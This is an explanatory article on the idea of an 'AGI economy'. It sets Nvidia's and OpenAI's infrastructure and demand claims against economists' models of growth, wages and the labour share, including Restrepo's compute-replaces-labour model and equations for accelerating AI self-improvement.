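# The AGI economy: the idea that the economy will reorganise around advanced AI, and the evidence for it

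## What people mean by an AGI economy

An AGI economy is one that relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a main input to production, with its infrastructure, firms and jobs arranged around it. In economic terms, AGI is AI that can do essentially all the work people do. No country has such an economy today, but companies are spending very large sums on data centres, chips and power supply for AI. Many of the people doing this spending, and some economists, expect the rest of the economy to reorganise around AI too.

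The term "AGI economy" has no single author and no agreed definition. Commentators, economic theorists and chip makers each have their own version of the idea, so two people can both predict an AGI economy and disagree about nearly everything that would happen in it.

### Three versions of the idea

In his 2025 essay *The AGI economy is coming faster than you think*, the engineer and economist Rohit Krishnan uses the phrase to mean the existing economy over the next few years. He sorts outcomes by whether firms adopt AI rapidly or gradually and whether the gains are broad or concentrated. He calls rapid adoption with broad gains a "Shared Upswing" and rapid adoption with concentrated gains an "Oligarchic Boom". In a third outcome, "Stalled Striation", the electricity grid lags, so adoption slows and the gains stay in a few places with plenty of power. He thinks rapid adoption is close to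 inevitable because investors are spending heavily, employers are testing replacements for workers and governments are mostly letting them. He considers it still open who will gain, which he thinks depends on how few companies own the computers, how fast the power supply grows, and whether people find new work in feeding, steering and checking AI models.

Krishnan's essay has AGI in its title, but its scenario for 2030 is fairly modest. World productivity grows one percentage point a year faster from 2027, a projection he takes from Goldman Sachs. He puts the total gain by 2030 at about 6 percent, though four years of one extra point come to just over 4. Entry-level white-collar employment shrinks by perhaps 30 percent, and US unemployment peaks in the high single digits. Incomes near the top rise by 15 percent while the median stays flat. All this would hurt a lot of people, but rich countries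 have had bad recessions with unemployment that high before.

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) uses "AGI world" and "AGI economy" in a far more drastic sense, as theoretical terms for the state an economy approaches in the long run once people know how to turn compute into any kind of useful work. Compute is computing power, usually counted in operations per second. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers could manage about 10²¹ as of 2023. On those figures, all the computers together matched somewhere between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, so the comparison is very rough.

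In Restrepo's model, the share of national income that goes to workers (the labour share) tends to zero as compute grows without limit. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of compute, although in the basic model total wages end up no lower than they were before AGI.

The industry's version of the idea doesn't need the term AGI. In *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang (2026) describes AI as "essential infrastructure, like electricity and the internet", in a stack that runs from power generation up to applications. Economists would call this a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most sectors use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. It lit houses and drove factory machines, and later made aluminium smelting and MRI scanners possible. Huang has a commercial interest in the comparison, because Nvidia's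 chips run much of the world's AI. The comparison may still be right, but it is a forecast about how far AI will reach.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

Nobody can date the start of an AGI economy without settling what AGI is, and the argument over that grew louder in 2026. In March, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* shows that his answer depended heavily on Fridman's test, which was whether an AI system could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang noted that Fridman hadn't said the company must last, and imagined a simple app that a few billion people use for 50 cents before it goes out of business. A minute later he put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

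Most definitions of AGI require more breadth than that. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, Kahn (2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student, who had in mind machines usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, came up with the term independently a few years later. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined it in economic terms in its 2018 charter, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

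That clause no longer seems to matter. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Huxiu, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the term no longer had any bearing on the Microsoft agreement and was now closer to a mission or a spiritual idea. Brockman was launching a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and he welcomed the reporters to the AGI era. Huang followed with "AGI has arrived". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists, and even a single benchmark score can be hard to interpret because it can depend on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, which drops AI agents into unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning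 from one request to the next.

Researchers don't agree on what AGI means any more than executives do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that general AI arrived years ago with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to take in the whole internet first. Musser, who reports both views in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, concludes that the term's meaning has shifted.

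Whether a system is called AGI matters less to the economy than what work firms can safely hand over to it. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only about 70 minutes at an 80% success rate. The same article describes a small AI-managed shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent and lost $62,000 in its first four months. One shop proves little, but this one fell far short of the billion-dollar company in Fridman's test.

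*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight competing definitions of AGI. To reduce some of the confusion, it distinguishes between when a capability exists, when companies build it into widely used products and workflows, and when it measurably affects things like productivity and jobs. Computer scientists mostly forecast the capability, while economists forecast the effects. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

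### Three claims that often travel together

The term "AGI economy" similarly covers three claims. The first is that companies are rebuilding energy supply, chip production and data centres for AI. The second is that firms and occupations will reorganise around AI. The third, and most ambitious, is that economies will grow in a different way and that wages and the ownership of income will change fundamentally. Huang makes all three claims in one sentence when he says AI reshapes energy, factories, work and economic growth.

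Companies can build data centres for AI without the wider economy reorganising around it. A fairly small number of companies can do the building, and they do it in expectation of demand that may not appear. Even if the demand does appear, it may change very little about how other firms work. Hundreds of millions of people could pay for chatbots, and advertising companies could use AI to choose better advertisements. Together they might use all the data centres' capacity while hospitals, banks and builders carried on much as before.

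Businesses can also adopt AI without reorganising around it. A bank might give every loan officer an AI assistant and keep its departments, approval steps and headcount. To reorganise, it would have to redesign lending so that software handles ordinary applications from start to finish and people handle appeals. That is a much bigger job, and having the technology doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it. Restrepo similarly argues that even when AGI can do every kind of work, compute is scarce, so it may make economic sense to leave some tasks to people and use the compute elsewhere.

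Krishnan's argument for rapid adoption shows how easy it is to confuse claims about the AI buildout with claims about work inside firms. Much of his evidence concerns the buildout: chip sales, the roughly $200 billion that the big cloud companies and Meta spent on AI and data centres in 2024, and the absence of regulators willing to stop them. His evidence about work inside firms consists of employers' trials of replacements and some tests at consulting firms, where AI assistants raised productivity by 30 to 40 percent. Those tests measured how much faster people did set tasks, so they don't show that their employers had reorganised.

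If the bank redesigns its lending and halves the cost of making a loan, it gets that saving once. Working out whether the economy would then grow faster year after year takes some arithmetic.

### A higher level of output and a faster rate of growth

Suppose an economy grows by 2 percent a year. A new technology could raise its output by 10 percent once, after which growth returns to 2 percent. Economists call this a level effect. The technology could instead raise growth to 3 percent every year, which they call a growth effect.

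| | At the start | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent growth, no new technology | 100 | 122 | 181 |
| One-time gain of 10 percent, then 2 percent growth | 110 | 134 | 199 |
| 3 percent growth throughout | 100 | 134 | 243 |

The two kinds of gain look the same after ten years. After thirty years, the economy with the one-time gain is still 10 percent richer than it would have been, while the one with faster growth is 34 percent richer. They are hard to tell apart early because a one-time gain of 10 percent rarely comes all at once. If it spreads evenly over a decade, it adds about one percentage point to growth in each of those years, so several good years of data could fit either kind of gain.

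Some economists have something more extreme in mind than either of these. An economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years. At 30 percent, a rate that appears in discussions of "explosive" growth, it doubles in less than three. In the strongest versions, the growth rate also keeps rising.

Total output is also a poor guide on its own, because a construction boom raises it directly. Economists therefore look at total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a bakery doubles its bakers and ovens and bakes twice as much bread, its total factor productivity hasn't changed. If the same bakers find a way to bake 5 percent more with the same ovens, it has risen by 5 percent. Building data centres adds capital, as buying ovens does, so it can raise output without raising total factor productivity. The larger hopes for AI depend on total factor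 productivity rising across a great many businesses.

### Where the main views part

The AI industry expects useful applications to raise demand for every layer of infrastructure beneath them, down to the power plant, and expects growth to follow. Some economists also predict large effects, but they use models in which AI replaces so much labour that output comes to depend on compute. In Restrepo's model, growth settles at a steady rate set by the growth of compute, while in others it accelerates. Other economists reply that some essential tasks will improve only slowly and will hold back everything that depends on them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, identify verification as one such limit, because the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of checking that the machine did it properly. Those who argue from history expect a delay. According to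 Sarma and colleagues, productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The same researchers caution that software can spread almost at once, and that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

What an AGI economy would look like depends largely on whether AI can do all essential work. If it can, the economy can grow by adding computers, but if there is even a little essential work that AI can't do, the speed of that work starts to matter more than the speed of the machines. People who agree on this can still disagree about how long firms need to redesign themselves and whether the supply of chips and electricity can keep growing fast enough in the meantime.

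Krishnan and Restrepo describe very different economies, but both expect the owners of compute to take most of the gains unless someone intervenes. Krishnan's suggestions include sovereign wealth stakes in the leading AI companies. Restrepo raises the possibility of treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it.

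## The AI industry's account: energy, chips, data centres and models as one production system

The fullest statements of the AI industry's case come from Nvidia, a chip maker, and OpenAI, which buys enormous amounts of computing power to run its models. Both describe power plants, chips, data centres, models and software as one production system, and both expect demand for the software to make the whole system grow.

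### The five layers

Huang begins his March 2026 essay with a change in how computers work. Older software, which he calls "prerecorded", followed instructions written in advance and retrieved stored data. An AI model has to work out each answer afresh. A news site can show one stored article to a million readers with little extra computing, but a chatbot that writes a separate summary for each reader has to do the work a million times. Heavier use of AI therefore needs more machinery and electricity, which was much less true of older software.

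He divides the system into five layers. Energy is at the bottom, because every calculation uses electricity. Chips turn that electricity into calculations, and their efficiency largely determines how cheap AI can become. Infrastructure, the third layer, is the land, buildings, cooling and networks that let tens of thousands of chips work as one machine. The fourth layer is the models that run on that machine, including models of proteins, chemistry and the physical world as well as the language models behind chatbots. The top layer is applications, such as legal assistants, drug discovery tools and self-driving cars.

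Huang writes that every successful application "pulls on every layer beneath it", down to the power plant. Suppose a law firm buys an assistant that reviews contracts. The assistant is an application that sends each contract to a model, which runs on chips in a data centre. If the firm's lawyers go from using it on one contract in ten to all of them, the company behind the assistant needs ten times as much computing to serve them. If enough customers do the same, the data centre fills up, its owner builds another, and a utility has to find power for it.

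Huang expects applications to keep driving demand for chips and energy even as models get cheaper. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model that its Chinese developer made widely available. He says it led to more applications, which increased demand for chips and energy, but he gives no figures. Cheaper models can have that effect, depending on how much use grows. If a contract review costs a tenth as much and lawyers order 20 times as many, total spending on computing doubles. If they order only five times as many, it halves.

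Huang calls energy the "binding constraint" on AI, meaning the limit that stops output from rising. In a keynote speech (Nvidia, 2026), he said that each data centre has a fixed supply of power. Its owner can install better chips, but "a one gigawatt factory will never become two". A gigawatt is roughly enough to power a small American city.

Energy can be the binding constraint and still be a small part of the cost. Huang puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site, without computers, at about $40 billion over 15 years, or about $2.7 billion a year. Running at full power, the site would use nearly 9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $600 million at an assumed 7 cents each. Paying double for electricity would cost the owner far less than leaving the site idle.

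The difficulty is connecting data centres to the grid at all. In an October 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote that critical equipment often takes more than two years to arrive and that one Midwestern transmission line took 13 years to complete (Lehane, 2025).

### The data centre as a token factory

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. AI companies commonly charge business customers by the million tokens. In the keynote, Huang said that data centres used to hold files and have now become factories that make tokens. As power is the fixed input, he judges each factory by how many tokens it gets from a watt. His reasoning amounts to a simple formula:

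revenue per second = watts of power × tokens per second from each watt × price per token

There is a trade-off between the last two terms, because customers pay more for larger models and faster answers, which yield fewer tokens per watt. Huang therefore expects the market to split into tiers, with a free service at the bottom, ordinary ones at $3 or $6 per million tokens, better ones at $45 and perhaps a premium service at $150. If an owner gave a quarter of a site's power to each of four tiers, he estimated, Nvidia's Blackwell chips would bring in five times as much per gigawatt as the previous generation, and the next generation, Vera Rubin, would bring in five times as much as Blackwell.

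This also explains his remark that a rival's chip might not be cheap enough even if it were free. An owner who has spent $40 billion on a site loses a lot by filling it with chips that produce fewer tokens. The argument is sound as long as power is scarce and customers buy all the tokens at the expected prices.

Huang tends to take those sales for granted. On an earnings call in February 2026, analysts asked him whether the big cloud companies could keep up capital spending of nearly $700 billion a year. He answered that in the new economy compute and revenue are essentially the same thing (Gerut, 2026). He reasoned that every company depends on software, all software will depend on AI, and "so every company will produce tokens" (Gizmodo). If customers pay for those tokens, he said, building data centres directly raises revenue.

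Tokens, like steel, bring in revenue only when people want them at a price that covers their cost. Huang calls tokens a commodity, and when every producer of a commodity expands at once, the price usually falls unless demand keeps up. The fivefold gain in his example assumes that token prices stay the same while supply jumps.

His evidence for demand is mixed. In the keynote he said he believed demand for computing had risen a millionfold in two years, because AI needed 10,000 times as much computing for its work and people used it about 100 times as much. He called this "the feeling that we all have", which makes it an impression rather than a measurement. He was more persuasive when he said that the rental price of Nvidia's six-year-old chips was rising, since companies wouldn't pay more for old chips unless they had work for them. He also expected at least $1 trillion of demand for Nvidia's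 newer systems through 2027. These are signs of strong demand from cloud companies and AI developers, but they are weaker evidence of demand from customers such as law firms and hospitals, whose spending must eventually support the system.

Two of Huang's examples show how much customers might pay. He imagined giving each Nvidia engineer a yearly token budget worth about half of a base salary of a few hundred thousand dollars, which would be $150,000 for someone earning $300,000. He also described a researcher using 50 million tokens a day. At $150 per million tokens, that comes to $7,500 a day and would use up the engineer's yearly budget in 20 working days. Huang thinks a research team would hardly notice the expense. That may be true of teams designing chips or drugs, but most companies would need to see very large gains before spending nearly that much.

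### OpenAI's case for building now

OpenAI makes a similar argument about demand and gives the government a larger role. *Electrons Are Destiny*, its infrastructure blueprint from September 2025, compares the AI buildout to railways, the electricity grid and the internet's fibre-optic cables. It argues that in free societies, people take up a new technology and markets then build what it needs. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users at the time, and the number of messages was doubling every eight months. Most of those users paid nothing, however, so the figures are better evidence that people like the product than that they will pay for the power plants.

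The blueprint also contains a prediction from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy". This could happen if chips and buildings became so cheap that electricity was nearly the whole cost, but on Huang's figures that is a long way off.

OpenAI asked the federal government for faster permits, loan guarantees so that AI companies could buy American-made chips, and use of the Defense Production Act to give data centres priority access to scarce equipment such as transformers and gas turbines. In return, it offered to cut its data centres' electricity use when the grid was under strain.

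OpenAI argued that, for chips, "demand must also be guaranteed". It is odd to need a guarantee if demand is already driving the buildout. The company could reasonably reply that chip factories take years to build, and that lenders want more security than a few months of rising use provides. A loan guarantee would still leave taxpayers with part of the loss if the demand didn't last.

In his submission the following month, Lehane wrote that an initial $1 trillion of spending on AI data centres and their supply chain could bring "more than 5% in additional GDP growth" over three years. He attributed this to an internal OpenAI analysis and gave no method. OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), a blog post from the same day, repeats the claim and doesn't give a method either.

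It's unclear what the 5 percent measures, but it probably means that the economy would be 5 percent larger after three years than it would otherwise have been. In an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, that's about $1.5 trillion a year. Spending $1 trillion evenly over three years would directly add about $330 billion a year, or just over 1 percent, and less after subtracting imported chips. The rest would have to come from knock-on spending or higher productivity, and Lehane doesn't say how much he expects from either. If most of it came from spending, much of the gain would fade once construction slowed.

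Lehane used the figure to support a request for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year, about twice what the United States added in 2024. He also asked for a manufacturing tax credit to cover AI data centres. A few months earlier, OpenAI (2025) had relied on unnamed "top economists" for its growth estimates, which ranged from a few percentage points of extra productivity to double-digit growth.

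### Taxes and a public wealth fund

By April 2026 OpenAI was writing much more about who would get the gains. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) sets out proposals for the arrival of superintelligence. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, OpenAI defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them. The company thinks the transition has begun, because its systems have progressed from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours, and it expects them to soon manage projects that take several months.

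OpenAI's main worry about taxes is that governments collect a lot of money from wages, which would shrink if AI replaced workers. If an insurer replaces a claims handler earning $60,000 a year with software, the government loses about $9,000 in payroll taxes from employer and employee, while most of the savings become profit. OpenAI warned that this could undermine Social Security and Medicaid if it happened on a large scale. The company suggested higher taxes on the capital gains of the rich, on corporate income and on sustained returns from AI, and possibly new taxes on automated labour (Fortune, 2026). Axios, in *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026), described the plan as inverting the tax code to deal with too much productivity growth instead of too little.

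A "Public Wealth Fund" would also give every citizen a stake in AI companies and in the firms that adopt AI, much like the sovereign stakes Krishnan suggests. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out the financing. To pay each of about 340 million Americans $1,000 a year from a 4 percent return, the fund would need $8.5 trillion. That is about ten times investors' recent valuation of OpenAI, which was roughly $852 billion according to Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers*.

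OpenAI said data centres should "pay their own way" on energy so that households don't subsidise them. It also wanted public-private partnerships to build high-voltage lines, on terms that protect taxpayers from commercial losses. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026) adds that the proposals include financial incentives for utilities and easier access to advanced conductors for the grid. Whether data centres would pay their own way depends on who funds those incentives.

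### What could prove false, and what nobody has argued

Parts of the industry's account can be tested fairly directly. If power is the binding constraint, data centres that have power should be busy, and many idle ones would count against Huang. His claim about demand reaching down to the power plant holds only if token use grows faster than chip efficiency. In the keynote he credited Blackwell with 35 times the performance per watt of the previous generation. At that rate, once the new chips had replaced the old ones, people could use 35 times as many tokens with no new power plants. Lehane's 5 percent could also prove wrong, but without a method or a start date, economists would struggle to tell when it had.

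Other predictions are too vague to test. Huang writes of AI that "every company will use it", but a plumbing firm that pays for one chatbot subscription would count as using it.

Nvidia and OpenAI also have different expectations about work. Huang argues that a job's tasks are only a means to its purpose. In his example, radiologists read scans to care for patients, so if AI reads scans faster, they can see more patients and hospitals hire more radiologists. In Nvidia's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*, an account of his appearance at Davos in January 2026, he says the number of radiologists has gone up and makes the same argument about nurses and paperwork. The argument works when cheaper care brings in many more patients and people still have to do the rest of the job. AGI would remove the second condition. OpenAI's tax proposals are for an economy where that has started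 to happen and wages no longer bring in enough tax revenue.

The biggest gap in Huang's argument is between useful applications and a reorganised economy. He told the Davos audience that the economic benefit will ultimately appear in the application layer, so his whole case for the lower layers depends on it. Yet he writes very little in his essay about how firms use the applications they adopt. He says that products in drug discovery, logistics, customer service, software and manufacturing are finding strong demand, but gives no figures. He then concludes that AI is reshaping how people organise work and how economies grow.

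Radiology is his most developed example, and it doesn't involve much reorganisation. The hospital in his story has more radiologists and more patients, but the radiologists still see the patients. It resembles the bank that gives each loan officer an AI assistant and keeps its departments as they were. The chain from software to AI to tokens doesn't show much reorganisation either. A company whose accounting program has acquired AI features is using tokens, but its accounts department may work exactly as before.

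Huang could try to fill the gap with an argument about competition. A law firm designed around AI might charge half as much as firms that had only bought an AI contract assistant, and those firms would have to copy it or lose clients. That argument would be reasonable, but he would still need evidence that firms designed around AI exist and can win customers, and it wouldn't show whether the change would take years or decades.

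### The charge that it is marketing

Nvidia and OpenAI both benefit financially if people believe this account. In its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in May, Nvidia reported about $75 billion of data centre revenue for the quarter. Half came from hyperscalers, the few companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, that own very large cloud data centres. OpenAI needs investors to finance years of spending far above its revenue.

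OpenAI's April proposals have drawn the sharpest criticism. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, calls them marketing copy presented as policy. He says the section on helping workers start companies with AI reads like a product pitch and gives the government no stated role. He also objects that the wealth fund would tie social programmes to the AI industry's success. A government that paid its citizens from AI profits might well hesitate to regulate the companies earning them.

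Salvaggio's best evidence is that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill with measures similar to the audits of AI models, incident reporting and wider public access to AI that the company now favours. OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto the bill, and he did. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected to a state doing the regulating, or to the bill's details.

Other critics doubt that anything will come of the proposals. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argued that changes this large need heavy political work, and that publishing proposals without it amounts to "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the document better than OpenAI's earlier ones, but noted that OpenAI's president was the biggest donor to a political group campaigning against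 Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law.

These are good reasons to doubt that OpenAI will fight for its own proposals, but they don't show that the proposals are bad or the forecasts wrong. A tax on capital gains, for example, would raise the same money whoever proposed it. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that OpenAI is the most interested party in the debate but that this is no reason to dismiss the document. She agrees with the company that governments are behind. The think tank Searchlight similarly advises lawmakers, in *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, to read the proposals sceptically and then hold OpenAI to them.

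A company's interest in a claim matters more when nobody else can check it. The research firm SemiAnalysis ran its own tests of Nvidia's chips and, according to Huang, found a larger gain in efficiency than he had claimed. No outsider has tested Lehane's 5 percent figure, and none can until OpenAI publishes the analysis behind it.

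## Economists who expect AI to transform growth and wages

Some academic economists predict much larger changes than the extra 5 percent that OpenAI has in mind. They publish their equations, so readers can see which assumptions produce their predictions. Restrepo's model is the simplest.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo treats the economy as a long list of kinds of work. People can do each kind, and so can computers, at some cost in computing power. The amount of any one kind of work that gets done is

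X = L + Q/α

where L is the number of people doing it, Q is the compute that firms devote to it, and α (alpha) is the compute it takes to match one person. If matching a translator takes 100 units of compute, an agency with five translators and 300 units has the capacity of eight translators. Total output depends on the amounts of every kind of work, and doubling all of them doubles output.

Restrepo assumes that people eventually learn how to do every kind of work by computer, so α is finite for each kind, though it may be enormous. He also assumes that the total stock of compute grows without limit.

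The assumption about work is bold because it covers plumbing as well as accounting, since computers can control machines, and even work that seems to need a human. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and he asks whether anyone would still insist on a person. He thinks enough compute can make up for whatever a machine lacks. Someone who would always prefer a human therapist, however good the machine, in effect assumes that α is infinite for therapy, so no amount of compute could replace a person.

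He then asks what happens if the amount of some kind of work stays fixed while the rest of the economy grows. If growth stops, or the price of that work rises without limit, he calls the work a "bottleneck". His examples include feeding people, producing energy, making deliveries and advancing science. He calls work "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests that crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges may be supplementary, and perhaps academic economics.

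Restrepo proves that computers eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose computers run more and more power stations but only people repair the power lines. The stations soon produce more electricity than the lines can carry, and one more repair crew becomes extremely valuable. At some point the crew's work is worth more than the compute needed to do it, so the owners of compute start using it to repair lines. The same must happen at every bottleneck, because the value of the scarce work keeps rising and the compute needed to do it is finite.

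That seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, by which two countries gain from specialising even if one is better at everything. Restrepo answers that when one country is much larger than the other, it ends up making both goods itself, and compute is like a country that never stops growing.

If all work is a bottleneck, output then becomes a simple sum:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is now the whole stock of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output from each unit of compute. Before AGI, a computer produces very little without someone to use it, so people and computers make each other more productive. After AGI, their contributions simply add together. Since Q keeps growing and H doesn't, output eventually grows at the same rate as compute, even without any other technological progress. Supplementary work that people keep for themselves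 adds another term but doesn't change this result.

### Wages when compute can replace anyone

In this economy, workers are worth the compute they save:

wage = A × compute needed to replace the worker

Suppose the compute that could replace a translator would earn $15 an hour in its best other use. No firm would pay the translator $20, because the compute would do the same work for $15. At $10, firms would compete to hire the translator and free up the compute. The wage therefore settles at $15. In the basic model, the amount a unit of compute earns (A) approaches a constant, so the translator still earns about $15 even if the economy has a thousand times as much compute.

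People whose supplementary work nobody automates earn less than this, because there are so many of them that replacing them isn't worth the compute. Restrepo thinks much of today's work could be left to people in this way, while compute goes to problems like fusion power and defence against asteroids. Many people might then keep familiar jobs but couldn't expect their pay to rise much.

The labour share tends to zero because it can't exceed H/(Q + H), and Q keeps growing. Current figures give an idea of how far it has to fall. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, puts the world's AI compute at about 10²² operations a second. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use an estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for a human brain. If that is what it takes to replace a worker, then

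10²² ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10⁷, or ten million workers.

The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, so this would add about 0.3 percent to the workforce. Even if a company released software tomorrow that could do any job, the world wouldn't have enough computers for it to replace most workers. At Restrepo's highest figure for the brain, 10¹⁸, the same computers could replace only 10,000 people.

Compute would have to grow about 350-fold for the ceiling on the labour share to fall to a half, and about 35,000-fold for it to fall to 1 percent. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, cites Epoch AI figures showing that the stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. If that continued, the ceiling would reach a half in about five years and 1 percent in about nine. At 10¹⁸ operations per worker, each date would come about six years later. These dates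 aren't forecasts, since AGI would have to exist first and trends this steep rarely last. But they suggest that the timing depends more on whether compute keeps growing than on the brain estimate, which is uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

Restrepo's result that total wages end up no lower than before rests on a thought experiment. Suppose 1 percent of the workforce, with a typical mix of skills, moved to a zone without AI and produced what they did before. If they earned less than that in the AGI economy, moving to the zone would raise total output, and in a competitive economy people would already have taken any such gain. The result applies to workers as a group, so those in particular occupations can still lose. It also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. If the zone needed land and energy that data centres also use, its workers would have to outbid the data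 centres' operators. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited because AGI would help expand the supply of both.

How workers fare during the transition depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms first automate the tasks that need the least of it and workers move gradually to the rest, so wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful and software is the obstacle, each breakthrough automates a task all at once. The last people able to do an essential job might earn a great deal until someone automates it. The economists Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in their *Discussion* for the conference volume, praised the paper for this analysis and called its subject a possible and radical future.

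### If physical work costs far more compute

Two economists who discussed Restrepo's paper in the newsletter Empiricrafting concluded that human work would probably keep the labour share above zero for centuries. That could still mean a share as small as 0.01 percent. Workers would keep a large share for that long only if compute grew slowly or some essential work were extraordinarily hard for computers to do. One of the two economists had given a 70 percent chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI than today, and raised it to 71 percent after reading the paper.

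Physical work is the obvious candidate. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, often take far more computing than things they find hard, such as mathematics. Bara cites estimates that imply a gap of between a hundredfold and ten-millionfold, and he builds it into Restrepo's model.

If automating physical work requires a very large but finite amount of compute, its automation is only delayed. In Bara's numerical example, physical work requires ten million times as much compute as cognitive work. Compute grows by about 22 percent a year, and machines take over physical work about 80 years after cognitive work. If compute doubled every seven months, the gap would be less than 14 years. The example's dates are unreliable, because Bara enters 10²² operations as a yearly total when the estimate he cites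 is per second. The mistake doesn't affect the 80-year gap, which depends only on the ratio of the two compute requirements and the growth of compute.

Workers keep a large share of income permanently only if α is infinite for some essential physical task, or if compute stops growing. Bara illustrates the infinite case with a standard Cobb-Douglas production function, in which each input earns a fixed share of income. If physical work's share is half, workers keep earning half of national income however much compute there is. Growth also slows. If compute grew by 20 percent a year and physical workers became 2 percent more productive each year, output would grow by 11 percent a year, the average of the two.

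Bara changes Restrepo's model by dropping the assumption that computers can eventually do everything. He presents the change as letting different kinds of work have different costs, but Restrepo's model already allows for that, because α varies from task to task. They disagree about whether robots will ever do the last essential jobs, and neither model can settle that.

### When self-improvement accelerates

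Restrepo also has a version of the model in which AI does scientific research. Discoveries get harder to make as knowledge advances, and he measures how quickly with a number, β (beta). Output then grows at

growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

If compute grew by 30 percent a year and β were 3, technology would improve by 10 percent a year and output would grow by 40 percent. Restrepo's equations imply that wages would also rise by about 10 percent a year, because better technology makes each worker's contribution more valuable, but the labour share would still fall to zero. Output growth would be very fast but steady, because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so AI's discoveries don't speed it up in his model.

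For growth to accelerate, AI's improvements have to feed back into AI. The simplest version is a system whose capability, C, improves at a speed that depends on how capable it already is:

dC/dt = k × C^p

The left side is the speed of improvement, k is a constant and p measures the returns to being more capable. Davidson and colleagues trace this way of looking at the problem to a 2019 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Here is what happens to a system that starts at 1 and at first improves by 10 percent a year:

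| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 years | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| After 15 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| After 19 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| After 20 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

When p is below 1, growth slows towards zero, although capability never stops rising. In the first column, growth has halved to 5 percent a year by year 20. When p is exactly 1, growth stays at 10 percent a year. When p is above 1, growth speeds up, reaching 20 percent a year in year 10 and 200 percent in year 19, and the equation gives infinity in year 20. Nothing real becomes infinite, so some limit that the equation leaves out must take effect before then. The prediction worth arguing about is the acceleration before that limit.

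Two forces decide what p is. A more capable system does more research, but the research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Trammell and Korinek write this as

growth of technology ∝ (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of technology)^β

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The number λ (lambda) measures how well research divides among more researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is 0.5, about 1.4 times as fast. When the researchers are AI systems and better software lets the same chips run more of them, research effort rises in step with technology. The p in the simple equation is then 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β.

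Economists can estimate the ratio λ/β by dividing a technology's past growth by the growth of the research effort behind it. For the economy as a whole, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found a ratio of about one third, well below the 1 needed for acceleration. But the efficiency of semiconductors has grown about five times as fast as the workforce improving them, although discoveries in other industries may explain some of that growth.

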